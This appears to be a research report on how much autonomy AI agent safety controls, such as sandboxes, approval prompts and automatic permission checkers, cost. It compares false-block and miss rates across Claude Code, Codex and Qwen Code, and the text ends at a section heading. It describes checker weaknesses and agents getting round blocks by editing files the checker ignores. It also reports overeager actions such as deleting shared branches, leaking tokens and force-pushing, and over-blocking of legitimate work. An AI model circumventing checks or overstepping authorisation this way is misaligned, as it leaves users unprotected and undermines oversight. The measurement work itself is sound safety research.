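# Defining and measuring how much autonomy a safety control costs an AI agent

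## What a safety control does to an agent, and what counts as lost autonomy

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A mistaken tool call can delete data or leak a password, so the companies that build and use agents put safety controls around them, such as closed environments, approval prompts, automatic reviewers and fixed rules. These controls are now common. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled almost a million tool calls by its customers and found that 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

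Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which an agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, or attempted changes to a production database. Safety controls that stop such actions also stop, interrupt or slow work that the user wanted done. This side effect is the autonomy lost to a control, and its size depends heavily on what one counts.

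### The agent loop and where controls enter it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools and some standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The program carries out any requested call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can continue for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message, which may report finished work or ask the user a question.

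The model requests actions, such as opening a file, by outputting text, and the surrounding program, called the harness, carries them out. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as the layer that holds an agent's constraints and control points. Most safety controls are located there, between the request and its execution.

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an action can reach. By default, Codex may read files, edit inside one designated folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Anything further needs approval. A sandbox restricts only the tools that engineers have placed inside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the agent's own command-line tool but not to tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

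Requiring human approval halts the agent's loop until a person answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could at first read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Adding another control can restore some of the autonomy lost this way. When Anthropic later added a sandbox in which the agent could act without asking, permission prompts fell by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

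A permission checker replaces the human reviewer with a program, usually a language model. In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without any check. Other actions go to a classifier unless the user's own narrow rules already allow them. The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs toward blocking, then reasons at length about anything it flagged. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change of default for individual and team plans in August. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a similar checker for Codex as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that it changes the reviewer but leaves the sandbox boundary as it was.

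A fixed policy, such as a ban on some command, involves no judgement at the moment of action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate kind called information-flow control, which labels every piece of data and treats anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted. It targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, once the agent has read a stranger's email, it can't make a payment unless a human approves. The policy checks the email's label, not its contents, so harmless payments need approval too.

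Finally, developers can train the model itself to resist attacks, typically on pairs of benign and malicious text. This method fits awkwardly in the list because it changes what the model requests instead of adding a gate to the agent's loop.

### Ability, permission and practice

Autonomy can mean what an agent is able to do alone, what it is allowed to do alone, or what it actually does alone. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues call the first self-sufficiency and the second self-directedness. Their example is the early Mars rovers, which could do a lot by themselves, but an error would have been so expensive that NASA had a large team of engineers manage them step by step. Bradshaw and colleagues call this unused competence under-reliance, and the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than it can competently handle, over-trust.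 They also argue that no single scale can measure autonomy, because a machine can be low on one dimension and high on the other at the same time.

Companies now write the same distinction into their rules. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that gives each agent two ratings from 1 to 5, one for capability and one for allowed autonomy. The organisation sets allowed autonomy at or below the capability rating, according to what could go wrong, whether someone can undo it and who answers for it. For example, an advanced coding agent that could plan and finish open-ended work from a goal (capability level 4) might run at allowed level 3, where its actions must have human approval, be reversible or have some other limit on the damage they can do.

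An agent's autonomy in practice can fall short of both. A product may let users switch off every approval prompt, but many will leave the prompts on. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let all actions run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, although everyone had the option. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, produced jointly by the model, the user's habits and the product's design. It reports a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more independence than they exercise.

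A test of capability therefore cannot replace a test of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without user involvement. It takes one example agent and one request, a question about the economic effects of generative AI, and varies the user's role across five levels while the agent's capability stays the same. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, reports that most existing evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

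Sandboxes, approvals, checkers and policies change what an agent is permitted to do and, through that, what it does in practice. They don't change its abilities, so the agent can do everything it could before if the control is removed. The effects on permission and practice can differ in size. A ban on deployment removes a permission but changes nothing in practice if nobody ever asks the agent to deploy. An approval prompt that people always accept doesn't stop the agent from finishing any work, but it changes how the work gets done a great deal.

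### Cost as a difference

The cost of a control is a difference between two runs of the same agent on the same tasks, one without the control and one with it. Let M stand for whatever one measures, such as the share of tasks finished correctly. Then the cost is M without the control minus M with it. (For quantities that ought to be low, such as minutes or interruptions, the subtraction goes the other way.)

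*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) shows why a model's failures without a safety control should be subtracted from its failures with one. Li and Zhao gave 97 benign office tasks to small open models, with and without training against prompt injection, and planted attack-like phrases in some of the tool results. Mistral-7B finished 50.5% of the tasks without the training and 1.0% after a form of it named SecAlign. The training therefore lowered completion by 49.5 points, and the other failures would have happened anyway. For Llama-3-8B, the same method lowered completion from 86.6% to 63.9%, a drop of 22.7 points.

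Comparing "the same agent" with and without a control requires keeping the underlying model the same. Li and Zhao also report a drop of only 1.0 point for Meta's version of the defence, but that version runs on Llama-3.1-8B, while the baseline score is from Llama-3-8B. The change of model may have caused some of the drop, or hidden some of the defence's effect.

Their experiment also shows why defence training is hard to classify with the gates. Models trained with the SecAlign or StruQ defence failed to produce a valid first action on between 46% and 77% of tasks, against about 3% or less for the untrained models. These failures came before the models had read any tool result. The training had damaged the defended models' ability to use tools. No checker had refused them anything, so removing a permission rule would not have restored the lost work. These models are small and far behind the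 agents people use in late 2026. Current systems could be damaged in the same way, but the size of the damage should not be assumed to be the same.

"Without the control" is also ambiguous. It can mean with no control at all or with the older control that the new one replaced, and researchers dispute which comparison is fair. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed to leave the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The automatic reviewer denied 7 actions, and 3 of those denials ended with a question to the user. The reviewer therefore gives the agent much more autonomy than manual approval would, but slightly less than unrestricted access would.

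### What does not count as a loss

A safety control is supposed to block harmful actions. Whether a block counts as lost autonomy depends on whether the user authorised the action, not on how risky it looks. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" has not clearly asked it to delete the branches on a shared server, and Anthropic counts blocking that deletion as correct. If the user had named the server and the branches, the same block would have counted as lost autonomy. We therefore can't count the 7 denials in OpenAI's snapshot as 7 cases of lost autonomy without knowing what the users had asked for.

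Authorisation is often vague, so the number of wrongful blocks a researcher counts depends on how they interpret it. Anthropic's checker treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it reads "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. A researcher who adopts that strict reading will find few wrongful blocks, but will find more in the same log if they instead treat an action as authorised whenever the user would have accepted it if asked.

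The agent's own mistakes do not count as lost autonomy either, so the subtraction removes them. For example, blocking a command that would have failed anyway because of a typing error takes nothing away from the agent.

Stops that the agent chooses itself are harder to classify. Claude Code often pauses on its own. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On their face, none of these stops are caused by a control. Yet Codex, as Bolin explains, inserts into the prompt a description of the sandbox and instructions on when to ask for permission. A question that follows from those instructions will look in the log like one the agent chose to ask. Similarly, 12% of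 Claude Code's stops were requests for missing credentials or access, and in some of these cases somebody may have withheld the access on purpose. A log from one deployment can't settle such cases, but in principle they can be settled by repeating the task without the instruction or restriction and checking whether the agent still stops.

### One task, four kinds of loss

An invented example shows what remains. A developer asks an agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request, which is a proposed change for colleagues to review. The agent proposes 50 actions, all of them within what the developer authorised. Early on it tries to delete an old cache folder outside the project. The permission checker blocks the command, and the agent tells the test program to ignore the cache instead. Later it needs a data file from an outside server. The harness stops for approval, the developer is in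 a meeting, and the answer comes after 20 minutes. The agent then finishes and opens the pull request. A fixed policy forbids it to deploy the fix to the live service, which the developer would gladly have left to it. (Claude Code's auto mode draws a similar line by default: its rules allow a push to the session's own working branch and block production deployments.)

Suppose that without the controls the job would have taken 49 actions and 30 minutes.

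| Kind of loss | What happened | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked legitimate action | The checker stopped the cache deletion | 1 of 50 actions, or 2% |
| Escalation | The download needed a human | 1 stop in 1 task |
| Delay | The developer answered late | 20 minutes on a 30-minute job, or 67% |
| Narrowed scope | The policy rules out deployment | Nothing in this task; all of any task that must end in deployment |

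The 2% is the false-block rate, the share of legitimate actions that a control blocks. The escalation would show up in TCR@k, the share of tasks finished correctly with at most k human interventions. This task would fail at k = 0 and pass at k = 1. A benchmark that measured only whether the agent finished would show no loss of autonomy, because the pull request exists either way.

The rows shouldn't be added together, even if they were in the same unit. The 20 minutes are the length of the escalation, so a sum of stops and delays would count one event twice. Converting everything to minutes doesn't produce a neutral total either, because it matters whose minutes they are. Replacing the blocked command takes the agent perhaps half a minute and the developer no time. The approval takes 20 minutes of elapsed time but only ten seconds of the developer's attention. If the developer then spends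 15 minutes deploying the fix by hand, the deployment ban takes the most attention, while the approval takes the most elapsed time.

Trębacz and colleagues list the signs of friction that they monitor in production for OpenAI's reviewer: the escalation rate, approval and rejection rates, added latency, user overrides and the commands that reviewers flag most often. These measures only cover actions the agent attempted, so they miss, for example, a deployment that a developer never requested because they knew the policy would forbid it. OpenAI does not try to estimate the total autonomy lost to the reviewer.

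## Blocking actions the agent was allowed to take

A control that judges actions one at a time can make two kinds of error. It can block a legitimate action, meaning one that the user authorised, or it can allow an unauthorised one. Each error has its own rate:

- False-block rate = legitimate actions blocked ÷ all legitimate actions
- Miss rate = unauthorised actions allowed ÷ all unauthorised actions

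Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, calculated both for Claude Code's auto mode, using a benchmark they built called AmPermBench. Some of its tasks ask the agent to delete stale branches from a code repository. On those tasks the agent proposed 32 actions, which the permission checker decided as follows:

| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 8 | 2 | 10 |
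| Unauthorised | 17 | 5 | 22 |

The false-block rate is 2 in 10, or 20%, and the miss rate is 17 in 22, or 77%. A user watching the screen would instead notice that 2 of the 7 blocks were wrong. That share depends on how often the agent tries something unauthorised. If the agent had proposed 1,000 legitimate actions instead of 10, and the false-block rate had stayed at 20%, 200 of the 205 blocks would have been wrong.

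The false-block rate and the miss rate mean little unless they are read together. A checker that blocked one action in five at random would have a false-block rate of 20% and a miss rate of 80%, which is close to the result above. Across all of AmPermBench, auto mode blocked 22 of 111 legitimate actions (20%) and 27 of 142 unauthorised ones (19%), so on this benchmark whether an action was blocked had almost no relation to whether the user had authorised it.

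### When a block is a loss

The false-block rate depends only on whether the user authorised each action. A block reduces the agent's useful autonomy only if three other conditions also hold: the agent would have taken the action without the control, the action served the task, and the agent had no equally good way to get the same result. Each of the four conditions is hard to apply in some cases.

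People dispute the authorisation condition most. On Anthropic's strict reading, "clean up old branches" does not cover shared branches, because the user may have meant only the local copies. AmPermBench uses a more mechanical rule, under which an action is legitimate if everything it touches matches the task's ticket number, owner and environment. Its vaguest prompts contain only the remark that a stale job "could use attention", but cancelling that job is still authorised in the reference answer. Anthropic's checker could reasonably block the cancellation on the grounds that the remark is not an instruction, which would be correct by Anthropic's standard but an error by AmPermBench's.

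A user can also authorise an action without supplying every detail. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but leaves out her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool, and the transfer is legitimate because the user chose the recipient. In an incident from Anthropic's log, by contrast, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. A tool supplied the missing value there too, but the user had not chosen that job.

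If a tester prompts an agent to propose an action, the agent may not have taken that action otherwise. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, wrote each test call into the agent's standing instructions so that the agent would propose it. A block in such a test is evidence about the checker, but the agent might never have tried the action in ordinary work. (When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call presented to it.) Retries can also make one loss count as several false blocks. In AmPermBench's tasks on restarting services, the agent often responded to a block by trying the restarts one at a time, and the checker blocked those as well. Without the checker, a single command might have done the job.

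An action can also be authorised but unnecessary for the task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) gives every task a "sufficient-authority envelope", which is the authority the task needs on each of six dimensions, such as changing files, running code and reading secrets. The excess on each dimension is the highest level the agent reaches minus the level the task needs. For example, if the task is to read a bug report and suggest a patch, any writing to files is excess. If the user had given the agent free use of the folder, an edit would be authorised, but blocking it would not hinder the task. Blocking an unnecessary action may still stop an agent from finishing its task, however. In a test described below, Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, often tried to write to its own memory file, which the task did not require. The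 write was refused and the agent left the task unfinished, possibly because of the refusal.

Anthropic reports that a false block usually leads to one retry, because the agent finds an alternative. But the alternative may bypass the control. When agents in AmPermBench could not find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored object, they edited the file that listed the jobs or objects. Auto mode does not check such edits, so an agent that does this after a block keeps its autonomy but leaves the user unprotected. "Equally good" must therefore mean equally safe as well as equally effective.

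The published rates below are based only on the authorisation test, not the other three, so they include some blocks that did not reduce the agent's autonomy.

### Anthropic's two-stage checker

Anthropic tested the two stages of auto mode's checker, the quick decision and the slower reasoning, on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

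| | False blocks, real traffic | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage only receives actions that the fast stage has flagged. It can release these actions but can't block any others, so adding it can only reduce false blocks and increase misses. In the figures above, it released about 95% of the legitimate actions that the fast stage had flagged (8.1 of every 8.5) and about 11% of the overeager ones (10.4 of every 93.4). This tradeoff is good if legitimate actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, as they do in everyday coding.

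The 17% is the least certain number in the table. It represents 9 of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the checker treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history.

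The checker's input also affects how many legitimate actions it blocks. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent nor an attacker could use them to get a dangerous action approved. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the checker missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

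The 0.4% may be a share of all tool calls or only of those the checker judged. Most actions in auto mode, such as file reads and edits inside the project folder, never reach the checker, and Anthropic describes its sample of 10,000 only as "actual Claude Code tool calls". If the sample includes calls that skipped the checker, the false-block rate among the calls it judged must be higher than 0.4%. For example, if 60% of the sample skipped the checker, the 40 false blocks would fall on 4,000 checked calls, a rate of 1%. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it decided which of the 10,000 calls were legitimate.

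These figures date from an early version that ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that hardening the checker had lowered its miss rate for dangerous actions from 12% to 7% on a set of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The announcement contains no new false-block rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the checker now blocks more legitimate work.

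### Tests on ambiguous requests

AmPermBench tests the same product on 128 much harder prompts, which cover four tasks: deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. Within each task, Ji and colleagues varied how explicit the instruction was, how many objects its wording could match, and whether the objects belonged to a low-stakes or a high-stakes environment. They placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, such as the user's job beside a colleague's job with a similar name. A language model then compared each of the agent's 253 state-changing actions with the list of permitted targets. A human relabelled 50 of these actions and agreed with the model on 44.

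Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions, which is the 20% given above. But 42 of the 111 were file edits that skipped the checker, so the checker blocked 22 of the 69 actions it reviewed, or 32%. The 32% measures the checker's performance, while the 20% is the rate a user experiences.

Auto mode blocked 6 of 65 legitimate actions (9%) in low-stakes environments and 16 of 46 (35%) in high-stakes ones. Of these 22 false blocks, 13 were on service restarts, many of them restarts of live services that the user had authorised. The miss rate fell only from 88% in low-stakes environments to 75% in high-stakes ones, so the checker responded to higher stakes mostly by blocking more actions, legitimate or not.

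*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) extended this test to three products with automatic permission checkers: Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each agent ran the 128 AmPermBench tasks and 244 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking and messaging tasks that contain prompt injections, for a total of 1,116 runs. A program placed between each agent and its checker recorded every action the agent submitted and the checker's decision. Yang and colleagues labelled an action legitimate if every target it named was on the task's list of permitted targets. They counted a missing verdict as a block because the products do the same.

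| Product | False blocks, operations tasks | Misses, operations tasks | False blocks, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 19 of 52 (37%) | 13 of 24 (54%) | 12% |
| Codex | 12 of 116 (10%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 0.7% |
| Qwen Code | 15 of 49 (31%) | 28 of 35 (80%) | 13% |

On the operations tasks, Codex's checker blocked the smallest share of legitimate actions (10%), but it also blocked only 7% of unauthorised ones. Qwen Code's checker blocked 31% of legitimate actions and 20% of unauthorised ones. Only Claude Code's checker blocked unauthorised actions more often than legitimate ones, at 46% against 37%. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant for any of the three products. The table isn't a fair ranking of the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions, and the agents proposed different ones.

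Yang and colleagues tested whether a more capable checker model would separate the two kinds of action better by sending the recorded requests again, unchanged, to a stronger model from the same company. Misses did not fall for Codex (77 of 84 with the usual model, 82 with the stronger one) or for Qwen Code (25 and 26 of 35). For Claude Code they fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Misses alone would have made the stronger model look like a better checker for Claude Code, but false blocks on the AgentDojo tasks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 legitimate actions (10% to 60%).

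Yang and colleagues also tested nine models on the same 227 recorded actions using one procedure, which removes the differences between products. The model that best distinguished unauthorised from legitimate actions still missed 29% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 30% of the legitimate ones.

### How 0.4% and 37% can both be right

Anthropic's figure and the one from Yang and colleagues differ by a factor of almost 100, though both are for nominally the same product. The checker changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5 between the two measurements, and the later sample is small (19 of 52 is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 50%), but neither fact comes close to explaining the gap.

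Most of the difference between the two results probably comes from the kind of work tested. Ordinary coding consists largely of running tests, installing listed packages and searching files, which a checker has little reason to block. AmPermBench leaves all of this out. Suppose that auto mode blocked 37% of legitimate actions on ambiguous operations tasks and nothing else. Its overall false-block rate would be 0.4% if about one call in 90 were of the ambiguous kind, which is quite plausible for a software company. The rise from 9% to 35% within AmPermBench also supports this explanation, because only the stakes changed while the product and the labels stayed the same. Ji and colleagues warn against reading their results as a refutation of Anthropic's.

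Differences in labelling may explain some of the rest. When a user asks for a clean-up and the agent tries to delete three stale branches that belong to that user, AmPermBench counts a block as an error. Anthropic may have labelled its traffic by its checker's stricter rule, in which case it would have counted the same block as correct and left it out of the false-block rate.

Which figure to use depends on the agent's job. For estimating how often auto mode will interfere with writing software, 0.4% is the better starting point. For an agent that will mostly clean up shared servers, 37% is the better guide, and 0.4% would be badly misleading.

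### The same operation, allowed or forbidden

In AmPermBench, legitimate and unauthorised actions have different targets, so a checker can do fairly well or badly by reacting to how a command looks. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this possibility with 50 scenarios, each with one fixed operation, such as a refund of a given amount to a given card. Each scenario has four versions that differ only in the evidence of permission. The operation is permitted in two of them, for example because a manager's delegation is active, and forbidden in the other two, for example because the manager has withdrawn it. A checker that always blocks refunds, or always allows them, gets exactly half of the versions right.

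Three security experts independently labelled the 200 versions, and all three agreed on 186. This suggests that people can agree about authorisation when the evidence is written down.

Some checkers can also tell lawful operations from forbidden ones. On the 160 versions kept for testing, half of them lawful, two of the eight set-ups made no errors: the general model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, which is built to apply written policies. Qwen3Guard, which is built to detect harmful content instead, had a false-block rate of zero because it hardly checked authorisation, and it allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations as well as all 80 lawful ones.

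Jing and colleagues also found false blocks caused by formatting errors. They asked the small model Qwen3.5-9B to return its decision in a structured format, with reasons and supporting evidence. This set-up blocked 70 of the 80 lawful operations. In 67 of those cases, the model's output broke the required format, so the software could not read a decision and stopped the operation by default. The model classified only the other 3 as forbidden. When the researchers forced the output into the correct format, 71 of the 80 lawful operations went through. The original set-up also stopped every forbidden operation, mostly for the same reason, so it would have received a perfect score if only safety had been measured.

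Adding a second checker can also block many more lawful requests. On a separate set of 1,215 access requests, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved 1 of 448 forbidden requests and failed to approve 10 of 767 lawful ones. Requiring Safeguard's approval too removed the one wrong approval but rejected another 171 lawful requests, raising the false-block rate from 1.3% to 23.6%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the wrong approval would have done, but a developer who looked only at the miss rate would not see the increase in false blocks.

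Some controls block legitimate actions because they measure something other than authorisation. Ahad and colleagues studied guardrails that estimate how strongly outside material has influenced an action, on the theory that a hijacked agent is acting on an attacker's text. They built 24 cases like the transfer to Alice and changed only whether a required value came from the user or from a legitimate tool. In all 24, the same authorised action looked more like an attack when the value came from the tool. On average, this changed the estimate more than making the action unauthorised did, for example by sending the money to someone else. One such guardrail, AttriGuard, blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Better instructions from the user would not fully solve this problem, because agents have to look things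 up.

A checker can also go wrong by treating risk as a stand-in for authorisation. It may block authorised actions because they seem risky, as auto mode did many times on live services, or approve unauthorised ones because the damage seems limited. Codex's checker rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage it could do. In one run by Yang and colleagues, it rated 30 unauthorised actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them, usually on the ground that the effect was small or reversible.

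### The part of the cost that comes from unstated permissions

Checkers did far better in the tests by Jing and colleagues than on AmPermBench. The most obvious difference between the two is that Jing and colleagues stated the permissions. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation. Of the 143 unauthorised actions their agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. A checker could not have known, for example, that the user wanted only their own files deleted.

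They then added one sentence to each request to state its scope. For a file-cleanup task, the sentence permitted deleting only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and to the login component. It gave conditions and did not list the files. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again:

| Product | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated |
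|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% | 2% | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 10% | 3% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 29% | 2% | 80% | 20% |

(The original-request figures differ a little from the earlier ones because the checkers don't always repeat their decisions. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.)

Both kinds of error fell together, which hadn't happened with the stronger models or with Anthropic's second stage. The actions and the checkers were the same in both conditions, so the added sentence must account for nearly all of the change. For Claude Code, making the user's permission explicit eliminated 40 of the 42 percentage points of false blocks. Those 40 points came from combining a checker with a request that left unclear what the user permitted, so either removing the checker or making the permission explicit would eliminate them. A simple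 comparison of the agent with and without auto mode would wrongly attribute them to the checker alone.

The two remedies have very different effects on safety. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, ran coding agents without any approval step on 69 operations tasks, varying the wording of each request but not the correct action. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent touched the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Vague requests thus produce many of the actions that make a checker necessary, as well as many of the checker's mistakes. When the agents in the study by Yang and colleagues repeated all 128 operations tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an unauthorised action. The checkers still blocked about 6% of legitimate actions for Claude Code, 1% for Codex and 0% for Qwen Code, and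 these remaining blocks can fairly be attributed to the controls.

A checker's rules can be underspecified, just as a user's request can. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that check each action against a list of rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. Beno works for Agent Approve, a company that builds such a checker. The test used synthetic tool calls, labelled by whether they were hazardous, not by whether they were authorised. With one-sentence rules, the model Jev 1.14 interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6%). Adding examples and counterexamples to show where each rule stops applying cut this to 12 (4.8%), and the share of hazards the model detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%.

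Beno's results also show how small error rates accumulate. With the short rules, the false-alarm rate per rule was 2.49%, but the checker tested each action against 23 rules, and one false alarm was enough to interrupt it. If the alarms had been independent, the chance of at least one would have been 1 − (1 − 0.0249)²³, or 44%. The actual rate was 30.6%, presumably lower because false alarms cluster on certain actions. Reporting only the per-rule rate would understate how often the checker wrongly interrupts an action by a factor of about twelve.

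Stating permissions does not always help. In the common procedure that Yang and colleagues used, the model GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 37% of legitimate actions under the original requests and 38% with the scope stated. There is also reason to expect smaller gains in practice, because Yang and colleagues took their scope sentences from the benchmark's answer key. The sentences were therefore complete and correct, and contained the rules that defined the labels. Real users forget exceptions, and often don't know which branches or jobs exist until the agent has looked. The researchers did not test partial or mistaken statements, or measure how often an agent would have to stop and ask the user for the missing permission.

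## Stopping to ask a human

If a control can't determine whether the user permits an action, it can stop the agent and request user input. False blocks can also lead to such a request. For example, Claude Code's auto mode requests user input after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

In February 2026 Kolluri and colleagues proposed two measures that count these stops. Let v(t) be the number of actions in the agent's run on task t that need a human decision. Then:

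- HITL load = the sum of v(t) over the tasks the agent completes
- TCR@k = tasks completed with v(t) of at most k ÷ all tasks

HITL stands for human in the loop and TCR for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent finishes with no help, and TCR@∞ is the share it finishes when a human will answer any number of requests. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks:

| Task | Completed | Human decisions needed |
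|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 |
| B | Yes | 1 |
| C | Yes | 1 |
| D | Yes | 4 |
| E | No | 6 |

Its HITL load is 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The six decisions on task E don't count, because the agent failed it. TCR@0 is 1 in 5 (20%). TCR@1, TCR@2 and TCR@3 are all 3 in 5 (60%). TCR@4 is 4 in 5 (80%), and allowing more human decisions doesn't raise it.

The load also equals the number of tasks multiplied by the shortfall of TCR@k below its ceiling, TCR@∞, summed over all k. Here that is 5 × (60% + 20% + 20% + 20%) = 6. The load can therefore fall either because the agent needs less help to reach the ceiling or because the ceiling drops.

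Kolluri and colleagues ran each agent on harmless versions of the tasks, let every action go ahead without asking a human, and counted the actions that a human would have had to approve. They left failed tasks out of the count because a person would probably refuse some of the agent's actions and give up on the task. In most failed runs, the agent kept repeating actions that the policy did not allow.

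### Results on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agent designs on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which cover banking, messaging, travel and office work. All four protect against prompt injection, but they consult the human at different points.

In the Basic design, a human must approve every consequential action, such as a payment. Basic-IFC adds information-flow control, so these actions need approval only once the agent has read untrusted data. Even then, the agent can send data without approval if every recipient is already allowed to read it.

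FIDES, an earlier system, hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work by storing it in a variable, which the model can pass to another tool without reading. The model can also read the variable, but many of its later actions will then need approval. Prudentia, the new design, builds on FIDES by giving the model the policies, so that it can take them into account when planning, and by letting the agent ask the user to confirm that a piece of data can be trusted.

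With o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the averages over five runs were:

| Design | HITL load | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% |
| Basic-IFC | 32.4 | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Information-flow control alone removes a third of the approvals without changing the share of tasks finished. Hiding untrusted text removes many more. Prudentia requires only slightly fewer approvals than FIDES, a difference within the variation between runs, but it finishes nine more tasks in every hundred without human help.

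Prudentia's lead was larger with GPT-5. It finished 72.7% of tasks alone and needed 7.3 approvals in total, while FIDES finished 57.1% alone and needed 41.3. This autonomy requires more computation. With GPT-4o, an older model, the average banking task cost 0.4 cents under Basic-IFC and 3.9 cents under Prudentia, which is still much less than the cost of a minute of a person's time.

### Approving ten actions or endorsing one email

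Prudentia can avoid some approvals by asking the user to endorse untrusted content, which means vouching for it. Suppose a user wants the agent to work through an emailed to-do list with ten items that each need a consequential action. The policy treats the email as untrusted, so an agent that simply reads it will need ten approvals. If Prudentia instead asks the user to endorse the email, it can then carry out all ten actions without asking again. The load for this task falls from 10 to 1, so the task counts toward TCR@1 instead of only from TCR@10 upward.

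Asking for endorsement can also stop an agent unnecessarily. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. The task required no consequential action after reading the email, so Prudentia read the untrusted text without asking for endorsement and finished without stopping. On tasks whose plan depends on untrusted content, Kolluri and colleagues report that choosing between the two methods cut the load by a factor of up to 2.5.

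One endorsement protects the user less than ten approvals do. A user who approves ten actions sees each one and can catch an item that the agent has misread. A user who endorses the email must judge in advance whether it contains a hidden instruction and then sees none of the actions, so one wrong endorsement lets all ten through. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow checks can replace human review only as a defence against attacks, not against a model's own misunderstandings. Part of the reduction from 10 to 1 therefore comes from dropping a check that could also catch the agent's mistakes.

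Some tasks need neither approval nor endorsement. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment on or upvote posts on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no human decisions, because the agent never had to read the untrusted posts to know what to click. The Basic design averaged 1.0 to 3.65 approvals per task, depending on the model and the website.

### How failure can improve the score

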